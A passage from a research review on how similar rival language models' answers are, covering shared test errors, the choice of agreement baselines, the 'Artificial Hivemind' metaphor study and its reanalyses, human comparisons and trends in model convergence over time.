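Besides difficulty, a baseline could account for some models being better at mathematics and others at writing code. Jo and colleagues prove that there is no natural point at which to stop adding such factors, because a rich enough baseline can explain any agreement.

The proof sorts questions by which models answer them correctly. Three models can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers, and m models can produce 2^m, so there are at most that many types of question. One type, for example, contains the questions that the first two models get right and the third gets wrong. Within a type, every model's result is fixed, so the models share no variation and count as independent. The sorting explains nothing, because the types only restate the agreement, but it is mathematically valid.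 In practice, too, the leftover correlations moved towards zero as the researchers raised the number of abilities in their formula from 1 to 64.

Data alone therefore can't settle how much agreement a baseline should explain. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which kinds of agreement to expect, then reporting results under several reasonable baselines and a varied set of models. That seems right, but the choice of baseline also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know whether companies are copying one another should use a baseline that accounts for question difficulty, because independent models would also make mistakes on hard questions. That adjustment is wrong for someone who wants a second opinion, because a mistake both assistants make is just as unhelpful when the question's difficulty caused it.

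A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how these purposes can diverge. Twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When language models did the ranking, about 20% received none, even with a different model for each employer. Some of those people were presumably poor fits whom careful human recruiters would also have turned down, so comparing the result with 0.3% overstates how much of the exclusion is due to similarity between models.

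Shared errors, whatever their cause, also matter when models grade one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model that graded others by its own answers overrated weaker models, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it made the same ones. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models with which they had higher chance-adjusted agreement, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Meta model right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on the multiple-choice versions was 41% and the Meta model's was 51%.

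In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) define models as independent if each learned from a separate random sample, however similar their answers are. If one such model has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular person, the chance that five of them all misjudge that person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The 20% is specific to that person, so the calculation already accounts for how hard the person is to judge. They also show why models trained on a shared dataset can fail together. If no member of a rare group appears in the data, every model trained on it may reject the same qualified person from that group. Rival language models learn from largely the same web, so there is no set of separately trained ones to compare them with.

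### Forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Across the three pairs of models, the errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro removed the questions where all three were extremely confident and right. The average correlation on the remaining 414 was 0.78. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

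Spiro compares the 0.77 with the correlation between individual human forecasters, which earlier research puts at 0.1 to 0.3. Interpreting this large gap also requires care with the baseline, because the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. Two forecasters who know nothing and always say 50% have identical errors on every question.

The Metaculus community's forecasts on these questions had a mean squared error of 0.084, and the models' ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. If each model's forecast were the community's plus independent noise, the models' errors would correlate at about 0.5. That is 0.084 divided by roughly 0.16, the variance of a model's errors after subtracting its average error. This is only an illustration, since real models don't start from the community's forecast, but it suggests that much of the 0.77 correlation could come from events being hard to predict. Some of it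 probably does reflect a likeness between the models.

Estimates of quantities show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough estimation questions. Each model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around their average, but the models' averages were wrong in the same direction. These errors had a mean correlation of 0.83 across the 105 pairs of models, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that give less weight to a few enormous quantities. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. Averaging all 15 models hardly changed the bias, but would have cut it by a factor of nearly four if the models' biases had been independent.

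Mistakes in the answer key would also make every model seem to err in the same direction. The researchers found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key and concluded that these were not the main cause of the shared errors.

### When there is no right answer

Most of these methods need an answer key. Goel and colleagues extend their score to free-form answers by assuming that two independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer. Chance agreement is then the product of the two models' accuracies. A request for a metaphor about time has no correct answer, so there are no accuracies to multiply, and the expected agreement would be close to zero. Almost any shared metaphor would then look like convergence, even one that people use as often as the river.

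Open-ended questions also vary in something like difficulty, since some have an obvious answer that nearly everyone gives. Jo and colleagues suggest converting answers to embeddings and testing whether they are independent once a baseline accounts for factors such as topic and style, but they leave open which factors to include. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compare answers with others that express different ideas about the same question, which requires deciding what counts as a different idea.

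Another option is to use agreement between people as the baseline, but the result depends on which people are chosen. Suppose two models pick the same metaphor half the time. In a hypothetical school class, half the children write "river", 30% "thief" and 20% "money", so two children chosen at random agree 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). In a hypothetical group of poets whose choices are spread evenly over 20 metaphors, two poets agree 5% of the time. The models' chance-adjusted score is 0.12/0.62, or 0.19, against the children and 0.45/0.95, or 0.47, against the poets. Neither group is the correct baseline for every purpose. The poets may be a better guide for someone commissioning an advertisement, and the children for someone worried that chatbots will make ordinary writing duller.

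On moral and political questions the choice is more contentious, because a view that almost everyone holds in one country may divide another. The date of the human data also matters, because people now write with chatbots. Spiro found that the correlation between the models' leanings and those of human forecasters across five subject areas was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. Neither figure is reliable with only five subject areas, but whether a researcher reported that models err like people would depend on the period chosen.

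A human baseline can also miss a kind of likeness that matters to users. If two models both matched the schoolchildren's distribution of answers perfectly, they would agree 38% of the time, as two children do. Their excess agreement would be zero, even though the models would be interchangeable.

Agreement on test questions is also a poor guide to agreement on open-ended ones. Tieman and Markou measured both for the same 38 models, using 100 open-ended prompts from the collection of Jiang and colleagues. The average excess of shared test errors was 0.141 for the pairs of models whose open-ended answers were closest by embedding and 0.139 for the pairs whose answers were furthest apart.

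## Do rival models give the same answers to open-ended questions?

Shared mistakes on tests don't reliably predict whether models will give similar open-ended answers, so researchers have to collect and compare those answers directly. Most of the current argument concerns one such comparison, by Jiang and colleagues, who called the pattern they found the "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed some of the same answers, collected new ones from newer models, and dispute much of the first team's interpretation. Neither team had a usable set of answers written by people, but a third study now provides a small one.

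### A hundred requests, 25 models

To get questions that people really ask, Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English messages that users had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to sort them by whether they allowed more than one good answer. This produced 8,817 queries with a single answer and the 26,070 open-ended queries already mentioned, which they named Infinity-Chat.

About 58% of the open-ended queries are requests for some kind of creative writing, 24% for an explanation of a concept and 15% for ideas (a query can belong to several categories). The amount of agreement to expect varies a great deal between queries. Two good answers to a query about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen will cover much of the same chemistry. Another query is a request for a blurb introducing an invented religion, where two responses could have almost nothing in common.

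The team tested more than 70 models on 100 of these queries and reports detailed results for 25 models, the strongest or largest from each major family. Each model's answers to the same question were usually similar. The average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to one question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and below 0.7 in about 8%.

Similarity between different models was a little lower, averaging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's models and the Qwen models that Alibaba sells as an online service tended to score higher than others, even when paired with models from other families.

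Some answers also shared wording. When asked for a two- or three-sentence description of a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The motto is weak evidence about rivals, because one company made both models. Schaeffer and colleagues note that identical answers are common whenever one answer is very popular, as when people complete "as busy as a". Human copywriters also use the stock vocabulary of advertising. Still, the iPhone phrases came from two companies' models, and Jiang and colleagues report that such overlaps were widespread.

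Rival models might agree because a question has one plainly best answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of models' answers, with 25 people judging each item. In 12,500 of these, people compared two answers to the same question, and they often disagreed about which was better. This suggests that many of the questions have no single best answer, though the evidence is indirect because the judges only saw answers that models had written.

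Reward models and model judges matched the average human rating less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues worry that tuning a model with these scores will push it towards one of several answers that people like equally well.

### One dominant metaphor, not two

The most famous result in the original study is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, which form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues made the plot with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and showed only the first two. The plot therefore leaves out variation in all other directions.

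Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers is lost when only the first two directions are kept. In the 2,150 metaphors that Jiang and colleagues had shared, from 43 models whose weights anyone can download, those two directions held about 18% of the variation. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own 750 metaphors, from 15 mostly newer models, the two directions held about 35%.

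The team then ran three clustering methods, which look for groups of nearby points, on fuller versions of the embeddings. At the main settings, the methods found between 4 and 44 groups in the shared answers, depending heavily on the method. Some coarse settings gave exactly two. When the team used shared answers from only 15 models at a time, two of the three methods found no more than three groups. Clustering alone therefore doesn't show how many kinds of answer there were.

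Based on the labels, the river appeared in 90.2% of the shared answers, compared with 80.5% of the new ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the shared answers, behind time as a thief at 4.5%. Weaving's share falls to 1.5% without one Qwen model that answered with long lists of metaphors. Weaving was more common among the newer models, at 13.6%, but 73 of its 102 appearances in their answers were later items in a list. The 25 models in the famous picture are a different set from the 43 here and include GPT-4o and other commercial systems, so weaving may have been more common among them.

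If anything, this correction makes the answers look more concentrated. Among the new answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time (0.851²). Most such pairs come from different models. For this request at least, someone who asks a second company's assistant will usually get the same metaphor.

Time is an unusually favourable example, though. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 11 other topics before collecting any data and asked the 15 newer models for metaphors about each. They had Claude Fable 5 assign one main idea to each of 100 answers per topic, then repeated this with a second sample. The table shows eight of the twelve topics and, beside the labels, how similar each model's own answers are to one another.

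| Topic | Average cosine within a model | Share of answers with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.850 | 71.5% | 1.57 |
| Time | 0.854 | 68.0% | 1.63 |
| The Internet | 0.845 | 62.5% | 2.40 |
| Travel | 0.772 | 42.0% | 2.95 |
| Love | 0.769 | 41.0% | 3.31 |
| Hope | 0.839 | 24.0% | 4.42 |
| Food | 0.741 | 24.0% | 4.33 |
| Nature | 0.789 | 23.0% | 4.90 |

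Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 39% of answers on average. That is a large share for 15 models answering open-ended questions, but far below the near-unanimity on the topic of time. The effective numbers leave out ideas that appeared in fewer than ten of the 100 answers.

Hope is an exception, because its cosine is nearly as high as that of time, but no idea about hope was nearly as common as the river was for time. Each model may repeat an image of hope that differs from its rivals' images, or the embeddings may reflect a shared tone more than the image itself. The table doesn't contain enough information to distinguish these explanations, because the cosines compare answers from one model and the labels cover all 15 together.

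### Different ideas can score above 0.8

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which typically have a similarity of about 0.1. By that standard 0.8 looks very high, since only about one unrelated pair in 2,000 exceeds it.

Answers to the same question are a tougher comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues took the 43 models' answers to 50 of the original questions and looked only at pairs that expressed different ideas. To find these pairs, they grouped the answers to each question by their embeddings and paired answers from different groups. For 15 of the questions, they also had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per question and label each answer's main idea.

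The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, as noted earlier. More important for the original claim, 20% of different-idea pairs exceeded its 0.8 threshold with Claude's labels, and 32% did with the embedding groups. Under that threshold, a river metaphor and a thief metaphor can therefore count as convergence.

The result also varied widely between questions. Under the embedding groups, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one question to 0.90 for another, and was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50. A single threshold for all 100 questions will therefore flag some where the ideas differ and miss others where they are the same. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, given one pair of answers with the same idea and one with different ideas, cosine similarity scored the same-idea pair higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

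This stricter baseline has weaknesses too. If the labeller splits ideas too finely, pairs that share an idea count as different and raise the baseline. The embedding groups come from the same embeddings they are used to judge, so Schaeffer and colleagues checked them against labels. And all the answers come from models, so if models have a common style that makes their answers more alike than people's, the baseline includes that similarity and the comparison misses part of it.

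Even so, Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8 in one version of their test, roughly twice the 32% and three times the 20%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it appeared in the original comparison.

That ratio is less relevant to rival companies than it seems, because the 61.2% describes answers from the same model. The excess mainly shows that a model repeats itself. The original text also describes the 61.2% as a share of answer pairs, but the matching chart for the main test shows shares of questions, sorted by their average similarity. If the 61.2% is also a share of questions, dividing it by a share of individual pairs isn't a like-for-like comparison.

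The closest comparable figures for different models are the original averages of 0.71 to 0.82. The least similar models therefore score about the same as the baseline for different ideas, and the most similar score about 0.1 above it. Independent writers would also score above that baseline, because some would have the same idea.

Suppose that pairs of answers with the same idea have a cosine of 0.85 and pairs with different ideas have a cosine of 0.70. The hypothetical school class in the previous section, where two children choose the same metaphor 38% of the time, would then average about 0.76 (0.38 × 0.85 + 0.62 × 0.70), which is near the middle of the range for models. To average 0.82, as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max do, 80% of the pairs would need to have the same idea. The 0.85 is invented, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why the top of the range is better evidence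 of convergence than the middle.

### Eight models among the 50 closest answers

An average can hide a few very similar answers from different models, so Jiang and colleagues also used another statistic. For each question, they pooled the 1,250 answers of the 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar ones and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about 8 models, and for some questions from more than 10.

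Schaeffer and colleagues call this the best-designed measurement in the original study, because it compares the models with one another and needs no threshold. But it lacks a figure for the opposite extreme, in which the models are interchangeable. In that case, the 50 answers would be like a random draw from the pool. Each model wrote 4% of the answers, so the chance that a given model is missing from the draw is about 12.5% (close to 0.96⁵⁰). The expected number of models in the draw is 25 × 0.875, or about 21.9.

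The observed count of 8 falls between 1 and 22, closer to 1. Nobody knows what count 25 independent writers would produce, so this result can't show whether models are more alike than those writers would be. The scale is also rough because the most similar answers are not a random sample. A single model that repeated one motto 50 times would fill the set and reduce the count to 1, even if the other 24 models agreed with one another.

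### Getting more variety

Jiang and colleagues also tried to make the answers more varied by raising the temperature from 1 to 2 and switching to min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. They set the fraction at a tenth, so if the top token has a probability of 60%, the sampler drops tokens below 6%. When the model is unsure and the top token has only 5%, the sampler keeps tokens down to 0.5%.

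The answers became somewhat less alike, but 81% of the similarities were still above 0.7 and 61.2% were above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as concluding that developers have to fix the problem by changing how they train models. They object that the failure of one sampling method shows nothing about other methods, and that the original study didn't test any change to training. Some of them had also reanalysed the human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p, and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in variety or quality. Min-p may therefore have been a poor choice for the test.

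Schaeffer and colleagues also tested changes to the request, using the same 15 models and 12 topics. They wrote five alternatives to the plain request for a metaphor. One added the word "creative", one asked for something original that avoided clichés, and one asked for inspiration from an unexpected field. Another told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, and the last told it to think of what most language models would write and then do something different. Each version produced 9,000 answers.

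All five versions increased the spread of the embeddings. Each beat the plain request in 80% to 92% of 108 comparisons, which covered the 12 topics, three measures of variety and three ways of grouping the answers. The poet version did best overall, and its answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones, so extra length can't explain the gain.

The labels show only that the most common idea became less common. Among the answers Claude could classify, its share fell from 48% to 34% with the poet version and to 35% with the instruction to avoid what other models would write. The number of ideas did not clearly rise. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

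The gains were also mostly within models. The poet version raised the effective rank of each model's own answers by 66% on average, but raised that of the 15 models' average answers, which reflects differences between models, by only 26%. On a simpler measure of how far apart those average answers were, four of the five versions brought the models 3% to 12% closer together, and the fifth moved them 4% further apart. Rewording a request therefore helps someone get ten ideas from one assistant, but does much less to make a second assistant's answers different from the first's.

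A company can add, behind the scenes, an instruction to be startling, so users would not have to write it themselves. But such an instruction suits metaphors better than advice about oxygen or wages. Jiang and colleagues argue that training could preserve variety by default.

The current version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues is more cautious than the passages that Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. It describes the metaphors as forming two "visually prominent regions" in the picture, where the quoted text described two primary clusters. A note beside the repetition results describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. The paper now treats training as one part of a broader approach that also includes sampling methods. These changes address several of the criticisms, though not point by point. The paper keeps the name "Artificial Hivemind" and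 still has no human comparison.

### What people write

The river's popularity and the high similarity scores don't show that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Models that usually choose it may have lost variety, or they may be reproducing a human habit. Telling which is true requires many people's answers to the same request.

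Human answers to open-ended questions have become hard to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced answers to three prompts, but they left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using existing human answers from OpenAssistant2, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers around the world to train chat assistants. The team took 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, 390 in all, each with at least three human replies. They had 23 models answer every prompt 50 times, using the same sampling settings and embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. The models belong to five families whose weights anyone can download: Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, and Cohere's Aya Expanse.

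| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people by 0.093. The 95% interval was 0.078 to 0.108 when the researchers resampled the prompts, and 0.055 to 0.126 when they resampled the languages too. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 scored above the human average. The other eight all included one of two tiny models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English, which lowers similarity without adding ideas.

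The gap also appeared between models from different companies. Every pair of model families averaged at least 0.717, so the result doesn't depend on comparing large and small versions of the same product.

On all 390 prompts, a second answer was still less similar to the first when it came from a different model than when it came from the same one. Switching models lowered cosine similarity by 0.107, slightly more than half the 0.200 gap between resampling one model and asking a different person. A user who consults a rival assistant therefore gets some extra variety, but less than a second person would provide.

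The human baseline is more reliable for these averages than for any single question. If half of all people would choose the river, there is a one-in-eight chance that three people would all choose it, and the same chance that none would. Three replies are therefore little evidence of how popular an idea is among people, and can't show whether models choose the river more often than people do. Over 390 prompts, however, these chance differences largely cancel out.

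Length is a bigger worry. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, and longer answers to the same prompt may overlap more simply because they cover more ground. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in similarity between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers hardly changed. But that check covered only repetition within a model and used other measures of similarity. They compared different models using full-length answers and a single embedding model, and the gap with people's answers there is less than half as large. Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity had little to do with whether two answers were of similar length, which is some reassurance, though they tested only pairs of chatbot answers.

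The volunteers were writing example replies for an assistant, which probably made their answers more alike than casual writing would be. If some of them pasted in a chatbot's text, that would have done the same, and the true gap between the volunteers and the models would be larger. On the other hand, the paper doesn't describe checking that each prompt was open-ended, as Jiang and colleagues did. Some prompts may have had a standard answer that the models knew better than the volunteers did, which would make the models look more alike for a reason that has little to do with lost variety.

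Schaeffer and colleagues had to leave open whether models share a style that raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. A comparison with people suggests they might. Two people's answers had an average similarity of 0.657, while model answers with different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72 on the same embedding model. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompts, languages and models were different.

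Basque was the only one of the 13 languages in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. It is also one of the three languages that the models translated into worst. More generally, Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translated into a language, the more its repeated answers resembled one another compared with people's. This gap in similarity was about 0.04 larger for each standard deviation increase in translation score, and the result held with three embedding models.

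The researchers acknowledge that this association does not show that learning a language well makes a model less varied. Each language had its own prompts, so some of the differences may come from the topics people chose. Ten of the 13 languages are European, and none is from South Asia. The study also left out commercial systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it did not test whether those are more alike than people.

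## Are models becoming more alike over time?

The comparisons so far treat models as a single group, even when their releases are years apart. Studies that follow successive releases seem to disagree about whether rivals are converging, drifting apart or becoming more varied, largely because they measure different things.

### The average distance between rivals is shrinking

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, collected answers from 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 everyday queries from the study by Jiang and colleagues and the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses for a common object such as a shoe. Each model answered every prompt once. They sorted the releases into nine periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different providers in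 the same period.

On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the everyday queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The fitted lines drop by 0.01385 and 0.00167 per period, or about 22% and 4% of the starting distances over eight steps. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for most users, because everyday queries are closer to what people normally ask.

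Some providers have many more models than others, so Patel and colleagues refitted the lines 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per provider in each period. Every line sloped downwards, so the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a provider. It may still depend on which providers are present, because the earliest periods contain few models and have the most influence on the lines. If the few companies active in 2023 happened to make unusually distinctive models, the average distance would fall as others joined, even if no company's models moved closer to a rival's.

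Qiu and colleagues found a similar result among the same five model families, so newcomers can't explain it. Fifteen of their 18 models come from these families, with one release from each family per year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between the families fell by 10.0% over those years.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, also found that later models tended to be closer to those in other families. They gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts and measured each model's average distance from the models in other families. The correlation between distance and release date was between −0.52 and −0.55 when they repeated the analysis with three other embedding models.

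This is weaker evidence about open-ended answers, because most of the prompts come from tests with right answers, such as school mathematics. Models can converge on those by getting more of them right. The oldest model, GPT-2 from 2019, also has an outsized effect on the trend and may account for much of the decline in distance between models. Its answers were on average 88.5 units from those of the other models, while the closest pair was only 6.8 units apart.

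Model families also remained recognisable. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour was from the same family, compared with about 5 expected if neighbours were assigned at random. Two other ways of comparing the models gave 17 and 14 instead of 21.

### More repetition can look like convergence

When each model answers only once, the distance between two models includes the variation within each of them. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the expected cosine distance between an answer from model A and an answer from model B is

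D(A, B) = ½|m_A − m_B|² + ½(W_A + W_B)

Here m_A is the average of A's embeddings, and W_A is the expected distance between two of A's answers to the same question. The first term is the gap between the models' typical answers, and the second comes entirely from variation among each model's answers.

Suppose two answers from the same model are 0.20 apart on average, for each of two models, and the gap term is 0.10. Answers from different models are then 0.30 apart. If both models become more repetitive, so that each one's answers are only 0.10 apart, the distance between models falls to 0.20, although their typical answers are as far apart as before. Someone who asks both assistants gets more similar answers, but switching assistants still adds as much variety as before, compared with asking the same one again.

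The variation term is large in practice. Qiu and colleagues found an embedding distance of 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a gap of 0.075 between typical answers, less than half of the distance between models.

Models also seem to be growing more repetitive. Qiu and colleagues measured this separately by collecting repeated answers from each model. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 of their 25 measures, and it fell on 17 of those. Some of the convergence that Patel and colleagues found could therefore be increased repetition. They acknowledge that a single answer is only one sample from a model's distribution and suggest comparing repeated answers instead.

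### Wording and habits are drifting apart

Embeddings are also only one way to compare answers. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 of the 25 measures and grew on 14 of those. The table shows some of the changes.

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching (InfoMatch) | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | +3.2% |
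| BLEU | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Response length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening phrase | +85.1% |
| Stock closing phrase | +169.0% |

Rival models now agree more often on whether to use a list, but less often on whether to end with a stock phrase such as "Let me know if you have any questions". The increase for sentence matching matters most for the question of convergence, because that measure was the closest to people's judgments of meaning. Differences in length could explain part of the increase, though, because extra sentences lower the score and the models' answer lengths have diverged.

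The count of 14 out of 21 also doesn't settle whether models are converging, because some of the measures overlap and a punctuation habit counts as much as the content of an answer.

The small number of models is a bigger limitation. Qiu and colleagues tested significance by resampling the questions, which shows that the changes hold across questions but not that they would hold for other companies' models. Five families make only ten pairs a year, and a change in one family's style affects four of them. The Qwen model also shrank from 14 billion parameters to 9 billion, and the 2026 OLMo model has a new architecture and lacks the final reinforcement learning stage that its predecessor had. Qiu and colleagues present the trends as descriptive and don't attribute them to any single factor. The series leaves out the large commercial assistants, which may have changed differently.

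*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) includes many of those assistants and does not use embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models for a single word in each of 96 categories, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Across all the models, 95% of the trees named were oaks. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers are given the other models' answers. An answer that makes up a share p of the other models' answers scores −log₂ p bits, so one that makes up half of them scores 1 bit and one that makes up a quarter scores 2. A lower average means a more conventional model.

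Six providers had at least five releases in the census, and within their product lines, later releases tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.27, p = 0.042). New companies joining the census can't distort this comparison because it follows each line separately. Google's Gemini models fell from 2.11 bits for 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash, so the later model's answers are about twice as likely among its rivals. OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models also became more conventional.

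Scores for Anthropic's Claude models also fell at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest in the census. But the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Scores for DeepSeek's models showed no steady trend.

The overall trend disappears once Parikh controls for tier, meaning whether a model is a company's flagship or one of its smaller, faster products. The score also compares each model with a pool of models of all ages, so it doesn't show whether the models available in 2026 are more alike than those available in 2023.

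Neither study tracks the ideas in longer answers. The river metaphor was somewhat less dominant among the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, but their two sets of models also come from different mixes of companies, so this is not evidence of a trend.

### Each model's claims are becoming more varied

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the University of Copenhagen, reached a more optimistic result about variety over time. It tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, from OpenAI and from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models answered 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. The requests were based on what real users ask for, such as an essay.

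Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims for each model on each topic. The variety of a model that makes many rare claims shows only in a larger sample, so they adjusted the samples to make coverage comparable across models.

The effective number rose from one release to the next in every family except Qwen, and the largest jumps came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Models' claims became more varied when the researchers gave them passages from web pages to draw on.

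Every model's output was still less varied than the results of a simple web search. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models, at 2,621, while up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic averaged 3,110. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but that percentage is how far Google's figure is above GPT-5's. GPT-5's figure is about 15.7% below Google's. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results covered less of the available range of claims than the models' samples did.

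This measures variety within each model, not overlap between rivals. Suppose one model makes only claims 1 and 2 about a topic, equally often, and a rival makes only claims 3 and 4. Each has an effective number of 2, and they share no claims. If their successors both make claims 1 to 6 equally often, each has an effective number of 6, but the two now make the same claims at the same rates. Rising variety within models is therefore compatible with the convergence that Patel and colleagues found.

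It is harder to reconcile with the finding by Qiu and colleagues that models repeat themselves more. The difference may come from the prompts. Qiu and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly, while Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 different requests about each topic. A newer model that follows the details of a request more closely could give more varied answers across the 200 requests and still answer any one of them in much the same way every time. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also cover different models, and Wright and colleagues counted separate factual claims, whereas many of the questions used by Qiu and colleagues ask for advice, ideas or creative writing.

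More claims are not necessarily better, either. Wright and colleagues note that variety has to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance, but they measured neither. A model that invents facts could score higher on variety than an accurate one.

### What would settle the direction

The best-supported trend is that competing models' answers have become somewhat more similar in general content, though only slightly on everyday requests. Growing repetition may explain part of this. Among small open models, some habits of wording and presentation have moved apart over the same period. It is still unknown whether models from different companies share more ideas than they did in 2023, because sentence matching suggests they share fewer and the one-word answers vary by company.

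A like-for-like study would follow the same providers over time and compare models of the same tier, such as one flagship per company per year. It would collect dozens of answers from each model to every question, so that researchers could report the distance between models separately from the variation within each model. It would use sentence matching and labels for the main ideas as well as embeddings, and the researchers would decide in advance which measures count as evidence of convergence. They would resample companies as well as questions to estimate uncertainty.

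One obstacle is cost, and another is that old models disappear. Parikh's census began with 31 prompts and later grew to 96, but some models were no longer available from the service that supplied them by the time the extra prompts were ready, and it has Claude 3 Haiku's answers to only the original 31. Researchers who want to compare today's assistants with those of 2029 will need to collect and keep large samples of answers now.

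## Do rival models hold the same moral values?

It matters more if every assistant gives the same advice on whether to leave a job, a marriage or an ailing parent than if every assistant compares time to a river. Embedding scores can't show whether assistants give the same advice, so researchers who study models' values have mostly borrowed their methods from psychology.

### Questionnaires, choices and reasons

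One method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that ten basic values underlie human motives in nearly all cultures: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to us) and universalism (concern for everyone). The Portrait Values Questionnaire contains 40 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each one resembles them. A respondent's score for a value is their average rating of the descriptions for that value minus their average rating of all 40. The ten scores form a value profile, which shows the relative weight the respondent gives each value. The method is awkward for models because they have no daily life to compare with the descriptions.

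Another method is to give models dilemmas and record their choices. In one scenario, a separated mother learns that her three-year-old is about to meet his father's new partner at a bouncy castle party, although she thinks the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting to clarify the agreement, and focusing on the fun the boy will have. Each option represents a different value, and a model's profile records how often it chooses each value. These choices are closer to the advice users receive, but they can only reveal preferences among the options the researchers wrote.

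Researchers can also let a model explain its judgment freely and then label the values in its explanation. This can reveal values that nobody listed in advance. As with the labels for metaphors, the labeller is usually another language model, whose biases affect the result.

### When the wording changes the answer

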